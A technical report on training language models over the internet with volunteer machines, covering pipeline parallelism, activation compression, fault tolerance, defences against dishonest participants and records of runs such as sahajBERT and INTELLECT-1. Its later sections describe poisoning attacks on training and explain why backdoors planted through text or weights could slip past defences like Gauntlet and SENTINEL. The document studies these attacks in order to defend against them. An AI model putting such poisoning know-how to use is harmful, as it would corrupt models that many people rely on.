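Pipeline parallelism lets these cards take part by giving each node only a few of the model's layers, known as a stage. Ten nodes that share a model with 10 billion parameters need about 12 gigabytes of memory each instead of 120. For very large models, data centres more often use fully sharded data parallelism, which also splits the individual layers. According to *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), every layer then requires an exchange among all the nodes that hold a piece of it, and this is the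 main reason data centres need links approaching a terabyte per second. In a pipeline, data only has to pass from one stage to the next. Each participant also holds only part of the model, and *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to stop participants from assembling a working copy.

### The square-cube law

The traffic in a pipeline grows more slowly than the computation as the layers get wider. A layer's width, d, is the count of numbers that represent each token as it passes through. A typical layer has about 12d² weights, and in the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. A stage with L layers therefore does 24Ld² operations per token and then sends d numbers to the next stage:

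operations per number sent = 24Ld² / d = 24Ld

Doubling a model's width doubles the data sent between machines but quadruples the computation, so a card of a given speed needs only half the bandwidth to stay busy. Data parallelism lacks this advantage because its gradients grow as fast as the weights.

*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) calls this the square-cube law. The name comes from a simplified case in which the data and the layer are both n × n matrices, so multiplying them takes about n³ operations and sending the result takes n². In a language model with a fixed batch, computation grows with the square of the width and communication grows linearly, so the ratio of computation to communication still grows in proportion to the width.

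They tested the law on servers with V100 data-centre cards, connected at 500 megabits per second. In the first three rows of the table, each server held one layer. In the last row, each server held three layers and rounded its activations to 8 bits. The percentages are the share of time the cards spent computing.

| Model | Width | No added delay | 100 ms round trip | 200 ms round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
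| BERT base | 768 | 18% | 3% | 2% |
| "xxlarge" | 4,096 | 32% | 15% | 10% |
| GPT-3 size | 12,288 | 82% | 60% | 49% |
| Three layers per server, 8-bit | 4,096 | 90% | 72% | 59% |

Wider layers kept the cards much busier. Deeper stages and numbers stored in fewer bits had a similar effect without widening the layers. However, the links were eight times faster than Epoch AI's home uplink. Even with these links, a delay of about 100 milliseconds, typical of machines on different continents, slowed the GPT-3-sized model by about a quarter.

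### SWARM's billion-parameter test

SWARM is a pipeline for machines that differ in speed and may go offline. Several nodes hold the same stage, which is a group of the model's layers. For every microbatch, a small program called a trainer picks one node from each stage, favouring the faster ones. If a node fails, the trainer sends the work to another node in the same stage. The nodes within a stage average their gradients, as in data parallelism.

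In the main test, Ryabinin and colleagues trained a language model with 1.01 billion parameters for about four weeks on 400 rented cloud machines, each with one T4, a low-power data-centre GPU. The provider could withdraw the machines at any time. The loss fell much as it did in an ordinary data-parallel run on 128 far more powerful A100 GPUs.

The model was an unusually convenient one. It had three stages of 16 layers, and all the layers in a stage used the same weights. It therefore needed as much computation as an ordinary model with 13 billion parameters but had only a thirteenth as many gradients to average. The researchers also measured the speed of a pipeline with ordinary layers, and compared both versions with an ideal network that had no delay and unlimited bandwidth:

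| Hardware | Shared layers, samples per second | Share of ideal | Ordinary layers, samples per second | Share of ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 T4 cards | 17.6 | 92% | 8.8 | 46% |
| 56 A100 cards | 16.9 | 66% | 8.0 | 32% |
| Both together | 27.3 | – | 13.4 | – |

With ordinary layers, the network reduced speed by more than half on either type of card. The mixed fleet was faster than either group alone, so strong and weak nodes can work together in one pipeline. With shared layers, however, it reached only 79 per cent of the two groups' combined speed.

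Even with shared layers and 8-bit activations, a node in the middle stage needed to upload 318 megabits per second and download 398 to keep a T4 GPU fully busy. Averaging gradients, streaming text and other tasks added roughly 100 megabits per second. SWARM made it possible to train a large model on unreliable machines, but a home upload speed of 60 megabits per second would have left most of each GPU's capacity unused.

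A volunteer can also avoid splitting the model by offloading, which means keeping the model in the computer's ordinary memory and copying layers to the card as needed. Ryabinin and colleagues compared offloading with SWARM, which splits the model, on 16 servers with four layers of each width. At a width of 4,096, offloading processed a batch of 3.2 million tokens in 34 minutes and SWARM took 44. At 12,288, offloading took 273 minutes and used up to 190 gigabytes of ordinary memory per server, while SWARM took 168 minutes. A computer with plenty of memory may therefore do better without a pipeline when the model's layers are narrower.

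### Sending coordinates instead of activations

Rounding activations to 8 bits makes them two to four times smaller, but training over home connections requires far more compression. Activations are harder to compress than gradients because the part left out can't be sent later. A node in SparseLoCo can hold back part of an update and send it in a later round, but the next stage of a split model needs the current microbatch's activations immediately, and later microbatches produce different ones.

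Errors can also build up from layer to layer. Suppose compression adds an error of at most e at each of L layers, and each layer can magnify an incoming error by at most a factor ν. The gradient that reaches the first layer may then be wrong by up to

e × (1 + ν + ν² + … + ν^(L−1))

With 32 layers and ν = 1.2, the upper limit is about 1,700 times e, though real errors may partly cancel. But in *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) compressed the activations of an eight-layer model a hundredfold, and training failed both when they kept only the largest values and when they used a low-rank approximation.

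Their own method changes the model so that its activations can be compressed without any error. It relies on the fact that a layer in a modern language model doesn't replace the numbers representing a token, but adds to them. If X⁰ holds the starting values, with one row of d numbers per token, then after l layers:

Xˡ = X⁰ + (what layer 1 adds) + … + (what layer l adds)

Each half of a layer has an output matrix, and everything that half adds passes through this matrix last. Subspace networks restrict the rows of these matrices to combinations of the same small set of k directions, so whatever the layers add is also a combination of them. This means k numbers are enough to describe it, just as two coordinates instead of three are enough to locate a point on a known tabletop.

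Let U be a d × k matrix whose columns are the k directions, at right angles to each other and of length one. Every node has a copy. A node sends

C = (X − P − T) U

and the next node recovers the full activations:

X = C Uᵀ + P + T

Here P encodes each token's position and T is a fixed table entry for each token. The receiver can look up both. Ramasinghe and colleagues added T because restricting the starting values to the subspace as well made the model worse. With P and T removed, the remainder lies entirely in the subspace, so the recovery is exact.

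The nodes send gradients back in the same compressed form. Earlier layers can change X only within the subspace, so the nodes can leave out any part of the gradient that points outside it without affecting those layers' updates.

Avraham and colleagues work through the case of a model with a width of 5,120 and passages of 4,096 tokens. A subspace with about 51 dimensions gives:

Full activations: 4,096 × 5,120 × 32 bits ≈ 671 megabits

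Coordinates only: 4,096 × 51 × 32 bits ≈ 6.7 megabits

At 200 megabits per second, an uncompressed transfer takes 3.4 seconds and a compressed one about 0.03. Avraham and colleagues designed for three forward and three backward transfers per second, which would take 4 gigabits per second without compression and about 40 megabits with it. Averaging weights among the nodes of a stage, which keeps their copies aligned, brings the compressed total to between 113 and 186 megabits per second, depending on numerical precision, and accounts for most of it.

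In tests by Ramasinghe and colleagues, compression removed almost all of the slowdown from slow links. A model with 2 billion parameters, trained over simulated links of 80 megabits per second, ran 16 times faster with compression than without it, and only 2 per cent slower than over links of 100 gigabits per second. Compression cut traffic a hundredfold, but speed rose by less because the cards' computing had become the limit. They also trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 64 L4 cards in four cloud regions, never placing two consecutive stages in the same region. Over connections of 60 to 350 megabits per second, it trained as fast as a copy within one region. Without compression it was 13 times slower. The machines were rented servers with data-centre cards, but the links were real and some were as slow as a home connection.

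### What the restriction costs

Ramasinghe and colleagues expected the restriction to do little harm because the output matrices of ordinary models drift towards a few dominant directions during training anyway. In the best test of this, the restriction did no measurable harm to a model with 640 million parameters trained on 12 billion tokens, about 19 per parameter. The restricted model reached a perplexity of 12.53 on C4, against 12.61 for an ordinary model trained for the same number of steps. On a collection of books, the figures were 12.67 and 12.79.

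The first version of the method stored the output matrices at full size and pushed them back into the subspace during training. Avraham and colleagues instead write each one as a product:

W = Z Uᵀ

They train only Z, which has k columns instead of d, and treat the trainable part of the token table in the same way. This cuts the trainable parameters of a 1.40-billion-parameter model by about a third, to 0.94 billion, and those of a 12-billion-parameter model by 28 per cent, to 8.6 billion. The reduction helps volunteers because nodes in the middle of the smaller model's pipeline had 35 per cent less to store.

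The smaller model used 40 of 2,048 dimensions. Over about 10,000 steps, or some 42 billion tokens, its loss followed the same curve with either way of storing the matrices, and both matched a centralised reference run. The more compact storage evidently did not worsen the loss. But both versions used the same 40 dimensions, so comparing them does not measure the effect of limiting the model to 40.

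The centralised reference run for Pluralis's 8.6-billion-parameter model also used the subspace, so the small difference in loss between the two runs reflects unreliable machines and connections, not the effect of the subspace. An unrestricted model of the same shape, with 12 billion trainable parameters, might have reached a lower loss. The 8.6-billion-parameter model was restricted to 1 per cent of the possible dimensions, compared with 2 per cent for the 640-million-parameter model, and was trained on far more text, 500 billion tokens.

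Splitting the model also makes it harder to let the weights of different copies diverge, as low-communication methods do. To save memory, a node in Agora discards its activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, and recalculates them for the backward pass, which adds about a third to the computation. If a different node recalculates them with slightly different weights, the gradient no longer matches the original activations. With a 1-billion-parameter model, Avraham and colleagues found that choosing the backward node at random left the loss about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps than returning to the original node. Agora therefore sends the backward pass along the same route whenever it can.

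*ResBM* (2026) describes another architecture for pipelines with little bandwidth between stages. Engineers are building it into IOTA, a network for training among participants who don't trust one another.

### Separate experts and separate blocks

Some layers of a mixture-of-experts model contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Learning@home, which Ryabinin and Gusev proposed in 2020, places the experts on different volunteers' computers. No computer has to store them all, and the router can use a different expert if one becomes unavailable.

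Sending tokens to their experts and back at every such layer takes a lot of bandwidth. If the router picks two experts per token, each layer moves 4d numbers per token. A pipeline with four layers per stage moves d numbers per token once every four layers, a sixteenth as much. Ryabinin and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the earlier system needed at least 1 gigabit per second and worked only with particular architectures. Data centres also have to limit this traffic. When DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, it limited how many servers each token could be sent to.

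*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a method meant to avoid sending activations during training. Normally an early layer can learn only from gradients that have come back through all the later ones. BlockTrain divides the model into blocks and gives each block its own task. The block receives the input text and a noisy version of the numbers that represent the correct output, and learns to predict that output. Each block handles a different range of noise. To produce text, the model starts from pure noise and passes it through the blocks in order, from the noisiest range to the least noisy. Nodes need to average their updates only with other nodes working on the same block, except for updates to a small token table that all blocks share.

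The best model had three blocks of four layers and predicted Wikipedia text one byte at a time. Its loss was 1.359, about 3 per cent higher than the 1.32 of an ordinary model trained as a whole. That is a respectable result for blocks that never exchange activations in training, but the whole model had only about 40 million parameters, judging by its dimensions. The lowest loss in a run over the public internet was 1.811.

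Toth and Oprisa also divided 12 layers in different ways and trained each version briefly:

| Blocks | Layers per block | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2.20 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.56 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.64 |
| 12 | 1 | 2.73 |

Every finer division made the model worse. This is a serious problem for volunteers, because the model is divided to fit on their small graphics cards. Wider layers might make small blocks more capable, but the experiment used only a width of 512.

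### Are larger models easier to split?

Avraham and colleagues argue that pipeline training over the internet gets easier as models grow. The computation per transmitted number is proportional to L × d × c, where L is the number of layers in each stage, d is the model's width, and c is the factor by which compression shrinks the activations. Developers usually make larger models deeper as well as wider. If the number of stages stays the same, doubling both width and depth also doubles the layers in each stage, so the bandwidth needed per unit of computation falls to a quarter. If the organisers double the number of stages instead, it falls to half. A fixed network delay also matters less in a larger model, because each microbatch keeps a node busy for longer.

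This reasoning is sound as long as nodes have memory to spare. A layer with 12d² weights takes 144d² bytes at 12 bytes per weight, which limits what a 24-gigabyte card can hold:

| Width | Memory per layer | Layers that fit | Operations per uncompressed number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,120 | 3.8 GB | 6 | 737,000 |
| 12,288 | 21.7 GB | 1 | 295,000 |
| 16,384 | 38.7 GB | 0 | – |

Once the card is full, widening the model worsens the ratio of computation to communication. The data sent per token keeps growing with the width, but the computation per token can't, because it depends on how many weights the card holds. The SWARM measurements don't show this effect because each server held one layer at every width, so servers held more weights as the model widened. The GPT-3-sized layer had nine times as many weights as the "xxlarge" one.

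Subspace compression reduces the problem because traffic depends on the number of dimensions in the subspace instead of the model's full width. Pluralis's 8-billion-parameter model is 2.5 times as wide as its 1-billion-parameter model but uses only 1.3 times as many subspace dimensions, though Avraham and colleagues draw no general law from two models. Agora also keeps the optimiser's running averages in the computer's main memory, so more layers fit on each graphics card.

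The layers in the last row of the table are about as wide as those of Meta's Llama 3 405B. If a single layer doesn't fit on a card even with offloading, several nodes have to share it and exchange data within the layer. Ryabinin and colleagues estimate that at 500 megabits per second, sharing a layer becomes practical only when it is more than 65,536 units wide.

Small cards also require more stages, which increases the network delay. In Agora, each microbatch returns to its trainer after every stage, once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. With seven stages and a round trip of 80 milliseconds, the delay is 1.1 seconds per microbatch. With 96 stages, one for each layer of GPT-3, it would be about 15 seconds. Nodes can work on other microbatches in the meantime, but only if there are enough trainers to supply them. Each trainer also joins the shared directory that machines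 use to find each other, and Avraham and colleagues report that the directory slows down disproportionately as it grows.

A pipeline runs at the speed of its slowest stage, and the more stages it has, the more likely one of them is short of machines. Ryabinin and colleagues simulated pipelines with 4 to 32 stages, using a record of machines joining and leaving their own run. Throughput fell as they added stages, even though they added machines in proportion, and even when machines could move to the stages that most needed them. With fewer, larger stages, however, each new machine must download more weights before it can start, and the machines in a stage take longer to average them.

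In Pluralis's live run, delay mattered more than bandwidth. Above the minimum of 200 megabits per second, faster connections did not help contributors process more. Contributors with the shortest delays completed an average of 98 batches per minute, while those with delays of 60 to 80 milliseconds averaged 58. Some of this gap came from hardware, since half of the machines with the shortest delays had L40S data-centre cards and none of those with the longest delays did.

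## Tests of failing machines, unequal hardware and dishonest participants

Most of the experiments on compressing updates and splitting models used reliable, equally fast machines run by honest participants. Volunteers' machines may fail or run at different speeds, and some volunteers may be dishonest.

Data centres can restart from a saved copy after every failure because failures are far enough apart. Meta's Llama 3 run was interrupted about once every three hours. If each restart had taken ten minutes, including repeated work, the run would have lost about 5 per cent of its time. In a network where a node leaves every five minutes, another node would leave before the restart had finished.

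### How Agora survives departures

Agora, which Avraham and colleagues built at Pluralis Research, keeps training when a node disappears. As in SWARM, trainers pass each microbatch from stage to stage through workers, the nodes that hold the model's layers.

The nodes jointly store a directory of which of them are online. Each worker renews its entry every 30 seconds, and an entry soon expires if it isn't renewed. Trainers read the directory about every 30 seconds, so they can detect a crash without a report.

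A trainer chooses among the workers in a stage by keeping a running total for each one. Each microbatch sent to a worker adds the microbatch's size divided by the worker's measured speed, and the next microbatch goes to the worker with the lowest total. If one worker processes ten passages per second and another processes one, a passage adds 0.1 to the first worker's total and 1 to the second's, so the faster worker gets ten times as many passages. If a worker stops responding, the trainer avoids it for a while.

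Pluralis gives each new worker the same place in the queue as the most heavily loaded worker in its stage, a practice it learned in an earlier open run, Node-0. The original SWARM software put new workers at the front of the queue to measure their speed quickly. But according to Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, slow machines that kept joining and leaving then got work ahead of fast ones, and the whole system slowed down.

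A stage takes an optimiser step as soon as its workers have processed 2,048 passages in total, with no fixed quota for any worker.

Every 20 steps, the workers in a stage average 5 per cent of their weights. They have up to 40 seconds to join the round, after which the group is fixed. Pluralis's servers each collect one slice of these weights from all the workers, average it and send back the corrections. Workers that have processed more passages count for more in the average. If a worker's data arrives too late, the server averages the rest without it. If a server fails to return its slice, the workers keep their own values. The round always finishes, but a worker that misses a slice has to wait 400 steps until those weights are averaged again.

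Contributors send weights but never compute the averages, because if a server that averages a slice of the weights fails, that slice goes unaveraged for the whole stage. Pluralis also ran the first and last stages of its 8.6-billion-parameter model on its own machines. The run therefore doesn't show that volunteers could train a model without a core of reliable servers.

A new worker downloads a saved copy of its stage, which is usually out of date by the time the download finishes. If it joined in immediately, its weights would pull the stage's average towards older values. For its first 400 steps it only receives averaged weights, which is just long enough to refresh all of them once. For another 100 steps it processes text to update its optimiser's running averages, but its weights still don't count in the stage's average. After those 100 steps, the old data makes up only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about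 0.6 per cent, of the running average of squared gradients.

A step in Pluralis's live run took about 50 seconds, so these 500 steps took about seven hours. A volunteer who lent a computer only overnight would have to switch it off soon after it caught up, and start catching up again the next evening.

A worker that fails in two of its last three averaging rounds shuts itself down, because its weights have probably drifted too far from the other workers'. It can then rejoin as a newcomer.

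### Agora's tests with 1 billion parameters

Avraham and colleagues first tested the averaging on its own, using stand-in models that exchanged realistic amounts of data without learning anything. They shut down up to five contributors in one stage while those contributors were sending their weights. More than 90 per cent of the data still arrived, and the following rounds were normal. Shutting down four of the machines that compute averages left some rounds incomplete, but later rounds recovered.

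They then trained a real model with 1 billion parameters, split into four stages with up to 16 workers each. Around step 4,500, they removed half of the workers from each middle stage. From step 5,000, they added workers that processed about half, a quarter or a tenth as many passages as the fastest worker in the stage. The loss stayed close to that of an undisturbed run with equally fast workers.

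Around step 6,500, they added workers with a network delay of 80 milliseconds. Averaging rounds now took up to 277 seconds, and 7 of the 36 delayed workers shut themselves down. The loss fell more slowly during this phase and then caught up. Over the whole test, workers joined about 87 times and left about 87 times.

A tolerance of ten to one would cover a wide range of home hardware. In Snewin's example, a T4 takes 0.25 to 0.35 seconds to process a batch that an RTX 3090 gaming card finishes in 0.04 to 0.07, a ratio of about five to one. But every worker in the test had the same L40S card, and the researchers slowed some of them by restricting their network connections. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* that combining gradients from cards that use different number formats can also introduce unnoticed errors. Pluralis mixed several models of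 card in its live run but did not do a controlled comparison of the effect.

A separate test measured how many failed averaging rounds training could tolerate. All workers ran at the same speed, but some hung or disconnected during averaging, in anywhere from one round in five to every round. While fewer than about 85 per cent of the expected workers completed each round, training nearly stalled at a loss of around 3.1. Once the faulty workers were gone, at about step 14,000, the loss fell from 3.04 to 2.97 by the end of the run.

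In a stage with 16 workers, 85 per cent participation allows only two to be missing. The threshold is only approximate because it comes from a single run in which the failures changed over time. Separate runs at 80, 85 and 90 per cent would give a firmer figure. Participation can fall much lower in practice. During Node-0, some workers at times averaged with only 10 per cent of their peers.

### Gauntlet's test of usefulness

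Agora's tests covered faults but included no dishonest participants. Its protection against dishonesty applies mostly when a node joins. A central service can check that the node runs an unmodified copy of the software, and gives it a signed credential that other nodes verify. The operator can later exclude the node by refusing to renew the credential. But these checks do not establish whether the numbers the node sends are correct, and Snewin calls the code check used in Node-0 a weak form of verification.

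A dishonest participant could copy someone else's update, invent numbers to save electricity, or deliberately damage the model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, a system for open runs that pay participants in cryptocurrency. A node called a validator applies a participant's update Δ to a copy of the shared weights θ and measures the change in loss, L, on a random sample of text:

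score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

β is a small step size. A useful update lowers the loss and scores above zero, while a harmful one scores below zero. The scores vary a lot from round to round, and in the live test the validator could examine only five participants each time. It therefore ranks those five and feeds the ranks into OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games.

This score alone can't expose copying, because a copied update lowers the loss as much as the original. Gauntlet therefore assigns each participant its own text in every round. The validator calculates the score once on that text and once on random text, and keeps a running record, μ:

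μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × sign(score on assigned text − score on random text)

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the record changes. A model usually improves most on the text it has just trained on, so an honest participant's μ rises above zero. A copier's update was trained on someone else's text, so the difference is positive about as often as negative and μ stays near zero. The final score is μ multiplied by the rating, so the copier's score is also near zero. The same test detects someone who registers twice and submits identical updates.

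The validator also checks a larger group of participants with tests that need less computation. Updates must arrive on time and in the right format, and each participant must send two values from every block of its weights, which show whether its model is up to date. Every failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so four in a row cut it to less than a third of its earlier value.

Payment rises with the square of the score. If the lowest score is zero, one participant with a score of 10 earns ten times as much as ten participants with a score of 1 each earn combined. This encourages people to combine their graphics cards instead of registering each one separately.

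Scoring can come too late to prevent damage. If 19 participants send updates of length 1 and another sends one of length 1,000, that one update can shift the average by 50 in a single round. Lidin and colleagues therefore scaled all updates to the same length before averaging. For a later model with 72 billion parameters, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026) scaled each update relative to the median length, which a single huge update barely affects. For example, lengths of 0.9, 1, 1.1 and 1,000 have a mean of about 251 but a median of 1.05.

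The controlled tests of Gauntlet did not include an attacker. In simulations, Gauntlet correctly gave a higher rating to a participant that trained on twice as much text and a lower one to a participant that was three rounds behind. The first live run, with 1.2 billion parameters, admitted anyone and paid real money, so it may well have attracted cheats. The 2025 paper reports that scaling greatly reduced the effect of faulty or malicious participants, but doesn't say how many there were or what they did. It acknowledges that some malicious behaviour could go undetected. The system also depends on its validators, since the validator with the largest financial deposit chose whose updates to include.

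### Averages that limit each participant

Scaling limits the length of an update but not its direction, so a group of attackers can still push the model the wrong way together. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, replace the ordinary average with a rule called CenteredClip. It looks for a point x at which the pulls from all the gradients gᵢ cancel out, with no pull stronger than τ:

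Σ (gᵢ − x) × min(1, τ / ‖gᵢ − x‖) = 0

If nine honest participants send the number 1 and an attacker sends −1,000, the ordinary average is −99.1. With τ = 0.9, CenteredClip gives 0.9, because at that value the nine honest upward pulls of 0.1 each balance the attacker's maximum downward pull of 0.9.

An attacker can still do harm by shifting the average slightly at every step, and researchers have defeated several earlier robust rules with updates designed to get past them. Gorbunov and colleagues therefore combine CenteredClip with spot checks. Before averaging, each participant publishes a hash of its gradient, a short code that changes if any of the numbers change. After the step, a shared random draw that nobody can predict or control picks some participants to recalculate the gradients of others. If a checker reports a mismatch, everyone repeats the calculation, and the group bans either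 the checker or the participant it checked, depending on which was wrong.

Occasional checks are enough to catch repeated cheating. If an honest checker examines one participant in 16 at each step, someone who cheats in 50 steps has a 4 per cent chance, (15/16)⁵⁰, of escaping detection.

Gorbunov and colleagues tested this defence against deliberate attackers on an image classifier and on ALBERT-large, a small language model. They found it effective even when almost half of the participants training ALBERT-large were malicious. The method assumes that most participants are honest and that everyone can access all the training data. It checks ordinary gradients exchanged at every step, so the result does not necessarily extend to DiLoCo or SparseLoCo, where a checker would have to repeat many inner steps.

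### Repeating the work exactly

Comparing hashes works only if honest participants get identical results, but different graphics cards may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. When each sum is rounded to three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) solves this with software that forces every card to do its additions in the same order. Two or more providers then run the same training job. If their results differ, a referee compares hashes of their saved states to find the interval in which they first disagreed. The providers repeat that interval, saving more often, until the referee finds the exact step and then the exact operation. The referee recalculates only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. With 20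 saved states at each level of the search, the providers repeat less than 6 per cent of the job.

Verde's referee accepts the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest, whereas CenteredClip needs an honest majority. This stronger guarantee requires doing all the work at least twice. Fixing the order of additions also made training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters about 60 per cent slower on an A100. Together, the duplication and the slowdown require roughly 3.2 times the computation of an unchecked run, a larger penalty than the quality loss from most of the low-communication methods. A cryptographic proof of correct training would avoid the duplication, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the training itself.

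Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. In proof-of-learning, the trainer saves intermediate states and a verifier repeats only the parts where the weights changed most, but researchers have demonstrated practical ways to fool it. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) aims only to make cheating unprofitable. If checks catch one cheat in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times what the cheat saves. This can deter someone who wants to be paid for work they haven't done, but not someone willing to lose money to damage the model.

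Exact checking also prevents participants from improving on the prescribed calculation. In Gauntlet's first live run, the loss initially fell faster than in a centralised comparison run, and Lidin and colleagues suggest that participants were processing extra text or tuning their settings. Verde would reject such work because it differs from the prescribed calculation. Gauntlet rewards work that lowers the loss, but can't determine exactly what the participant did.

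### False results inside a pipeline

Robust averaging can't protect a pipeline from false activations, because these go straight to the next stage without being averaged. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) puts trusted verifiers between the stages. Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations and gradients that pass through it, and flags a worker whose output is unusually far from that average. The system bans a worker after five ordinary violations or one extreme violation. Trainers in a system such as SWARM could act as the verifiers, since all the data already passes through them.

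The main tests trained a model with 600 million parameters on 128 workers. A quarter of the workers in each stage were malicious, but only a quarter of those attacked at any one time. Without an attack, the loss was 3.82.

| What the attackers sent | Loss without checks | Loss with SENTINEL | Attackers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of zero | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 100% |
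| Random gradients | 9.60 | 3.82 | 100% |
| Gradients replaced with disguised noise | 4.18 | 3.94 | 79% |
| Gradients with 1% of signs flipped | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0% |

SENTINEL stopped the attacks that would have ruined the model. It also caught attackers who knew how it worked and imitated its running average. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks too small to detect do little damage, but the loss of 3.99 in the last row is about 4.5 per cent above normal. If loss and compute are related as they were in the DiLoCo scaling study, that is like losing 60 per cent of the training compute. The conversion is only a rough guide for a model trained for 5,000 steps, but losing that much compute would be serious for a volunteer project.

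The verifiers also banned honest workers. When 37.5 per cent of workers were malicious and used a mixture of attacks, about one ban in six was a mistake. In a test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model and attackers who sent old activations, the verifiers banned five honest workers for every three attackers. That was also the ratio of honest to malicious workers, so the bans were no better than chance. An honest volunteer's machine with outdated weights may look similar to an attacker sending old data. These experiments didn't test the detector on workers with widely differing speeds, and Agora's tests of slow workers included no attackers.

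SENTINEL further assumes that fewer than half of the workers in every stage are malicious. Attackers who are a small minority overall could still end up concentrated in one stage. If the system assigns workers at random to p stages of d workers each, Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that every stage has an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε, provided the number of attackers is no more than

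dp/2 − p × √((d/2) × ln(p/ε))

With five stages of 16 workers each, the formula guarantees safety with 99 per cent probability against only 4 attackers out of 80 workers. With 100 workers per stage, it allows 161 out of 500. The formula is cautious, so a small network may tolerate more attackers, but larger stages are safer. Someone could still exceed the limit by registering many machines under different names.

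### Poisoning that leaves the loss unchanged

The attacks in these tests aimed to stop the model from learning. A more patient attacker might leave the model's general ability intact and teach it a harmful response to some rare kind of input. This is called a backdoor, and the attacker could introduce it through the training text or by changing the weights.

Gauntlet would be unlikely to reject such an update if it also lowered the loss on ordinary text. SENTINEL looks for unusual activations and gradients, and Dolatabadi and colleagues say that it does not address backdoors. Repeating a participant's calculation can reveal whether they departed from the prescribed one, but if the prescribed text is poisoned, the repeated calculation will produce the same harmful update. Poisoning is harder to control in open systems that let participants add their own text, because a checker may not know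 what text they used.

None of these experiments tested whether the defences would remove a backdoor planted during training over the internet. A loss curve close to that of a centralised run is good evidence that a system has coped with slow and failing machines, but it can't rule out a backdoor.

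## Records of pre-training runs held over the internet

Pre-training is the long first phase in which a language model learns from general text, before its developers adapt it to conversation or other uses. Since 2021, several groups have pre-trained models over the internet on machines they did not own. The organisers had to deal with slow connections, failures and unfamiliar participants all at once, and also had to find enough people willing to take part.

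| Run | Year | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Hardware per participant | Who could join | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sahajBERT | 2021 | 18 million | – | about 10²¹ at most | Single graphics cards | Approved volunteers | None |
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Server with eight H100 chips | Invited partners and people who rented chips for the run | None; renters paid |
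| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Server able to hold the whole model | Invited partners | None reported |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Server with at least eight B200 chips | Anyone with the hardware | Cryptocurrency |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | One consumer or workstation card | Anyone with the hardware, up to 60 nodes at a time | None reported |
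| CrowdGPT | 2026 | 658 million | None reported | None reported | Small enough for a home card | Anyone, by design | None reported |

The FLOP totals for INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B come from a standard approximation:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the forward pass takes two operations per weight and the backward pass takes about four. Avraham and colleagues measured the total for Pluralis-8B directly.

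The largest runs used the hardware least like a home computer. Covenant-72B took about 15 times as much computation as Pluralis-8B, but each of its participants needed a server full of data-centre chips. The run most like SETI@home was sahajBERT, which needed the least computation of the five runs that have trained a model.

### A Bengali model

The earliest of these runs tested DeDLOC, a method by Diskin and colleagues for training on machines with unequal speeds and connections. Forty volunteers trained sahajBERT, a Bengali language model, in about eight days. Few good models existed for Bengali at the time, so its speakers had a reason to care about the result. Many volunteers used graphics cards that Google lends for free through its online services Colab and Kaggle, so Google in effect donated part of the computing.

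In a comparison run, eight V100 data-centre cards took 1.8 times as long. At full speed, those cards could have done at most about 10²¹ operations in that time, which gives the upper limit in the table. On two Bengali tests, sahajBERT performed about as well as much larger multilingual models.

This is the clearest case of volunteer training in the table, because the participants worked unpaid and mostly with modest hardware, but Lidin and colleagues say it relied on approved contributors. The model was also unusually easy to share because, like SWARM's test model, it reused the same weights in many layers, which left it with only 18 million. A home connection with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second can send its full 32-bit gradient in about ten seconds.

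Max Ryabinin, who co-wrote the DeDLOC paper, later worked on SWARM and INTELLECT-1. Avraham and colleagues describe Agora's training scheme as closest to SWARM.

### INTELLECT-1 and Consilience 40B

The company Prime Intellect organised the training of INTELLECT-1 on up to 14 nodes at a time, each a server with eight H100 data-centre chips. Every node held the whole model and trained it with DiLoCo, exchanging 8-bit pseudo-gradients every 100 inner steps. Lidin and colleagues report that the 100 steps took about 38 minutes and each exchange took another 8.3 minutes, so the chips spent 82 per cent of the time computing.

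If the whole 8.3 minutes went on an ordinary ring all-reduce, each node uploaded:

2 × 13/14 × 10 gigabytes ≈ 18.6 gigabytes

That works out to about 300 megabits per second, five times the home uplink in Epoch AI's calculation.

According to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*, members of the public could contribute only by renting H100 chips that Prime Intellect had selected, at around $20 an hour, through the company's own platform. The article expected people to be able to use their own hardware later. Renting a chip for somebody else's training run is closer to crowdfunding than to volunteer computing. It is some evidence of people's willingness to give money, but not of how well the method would work on their home computers.

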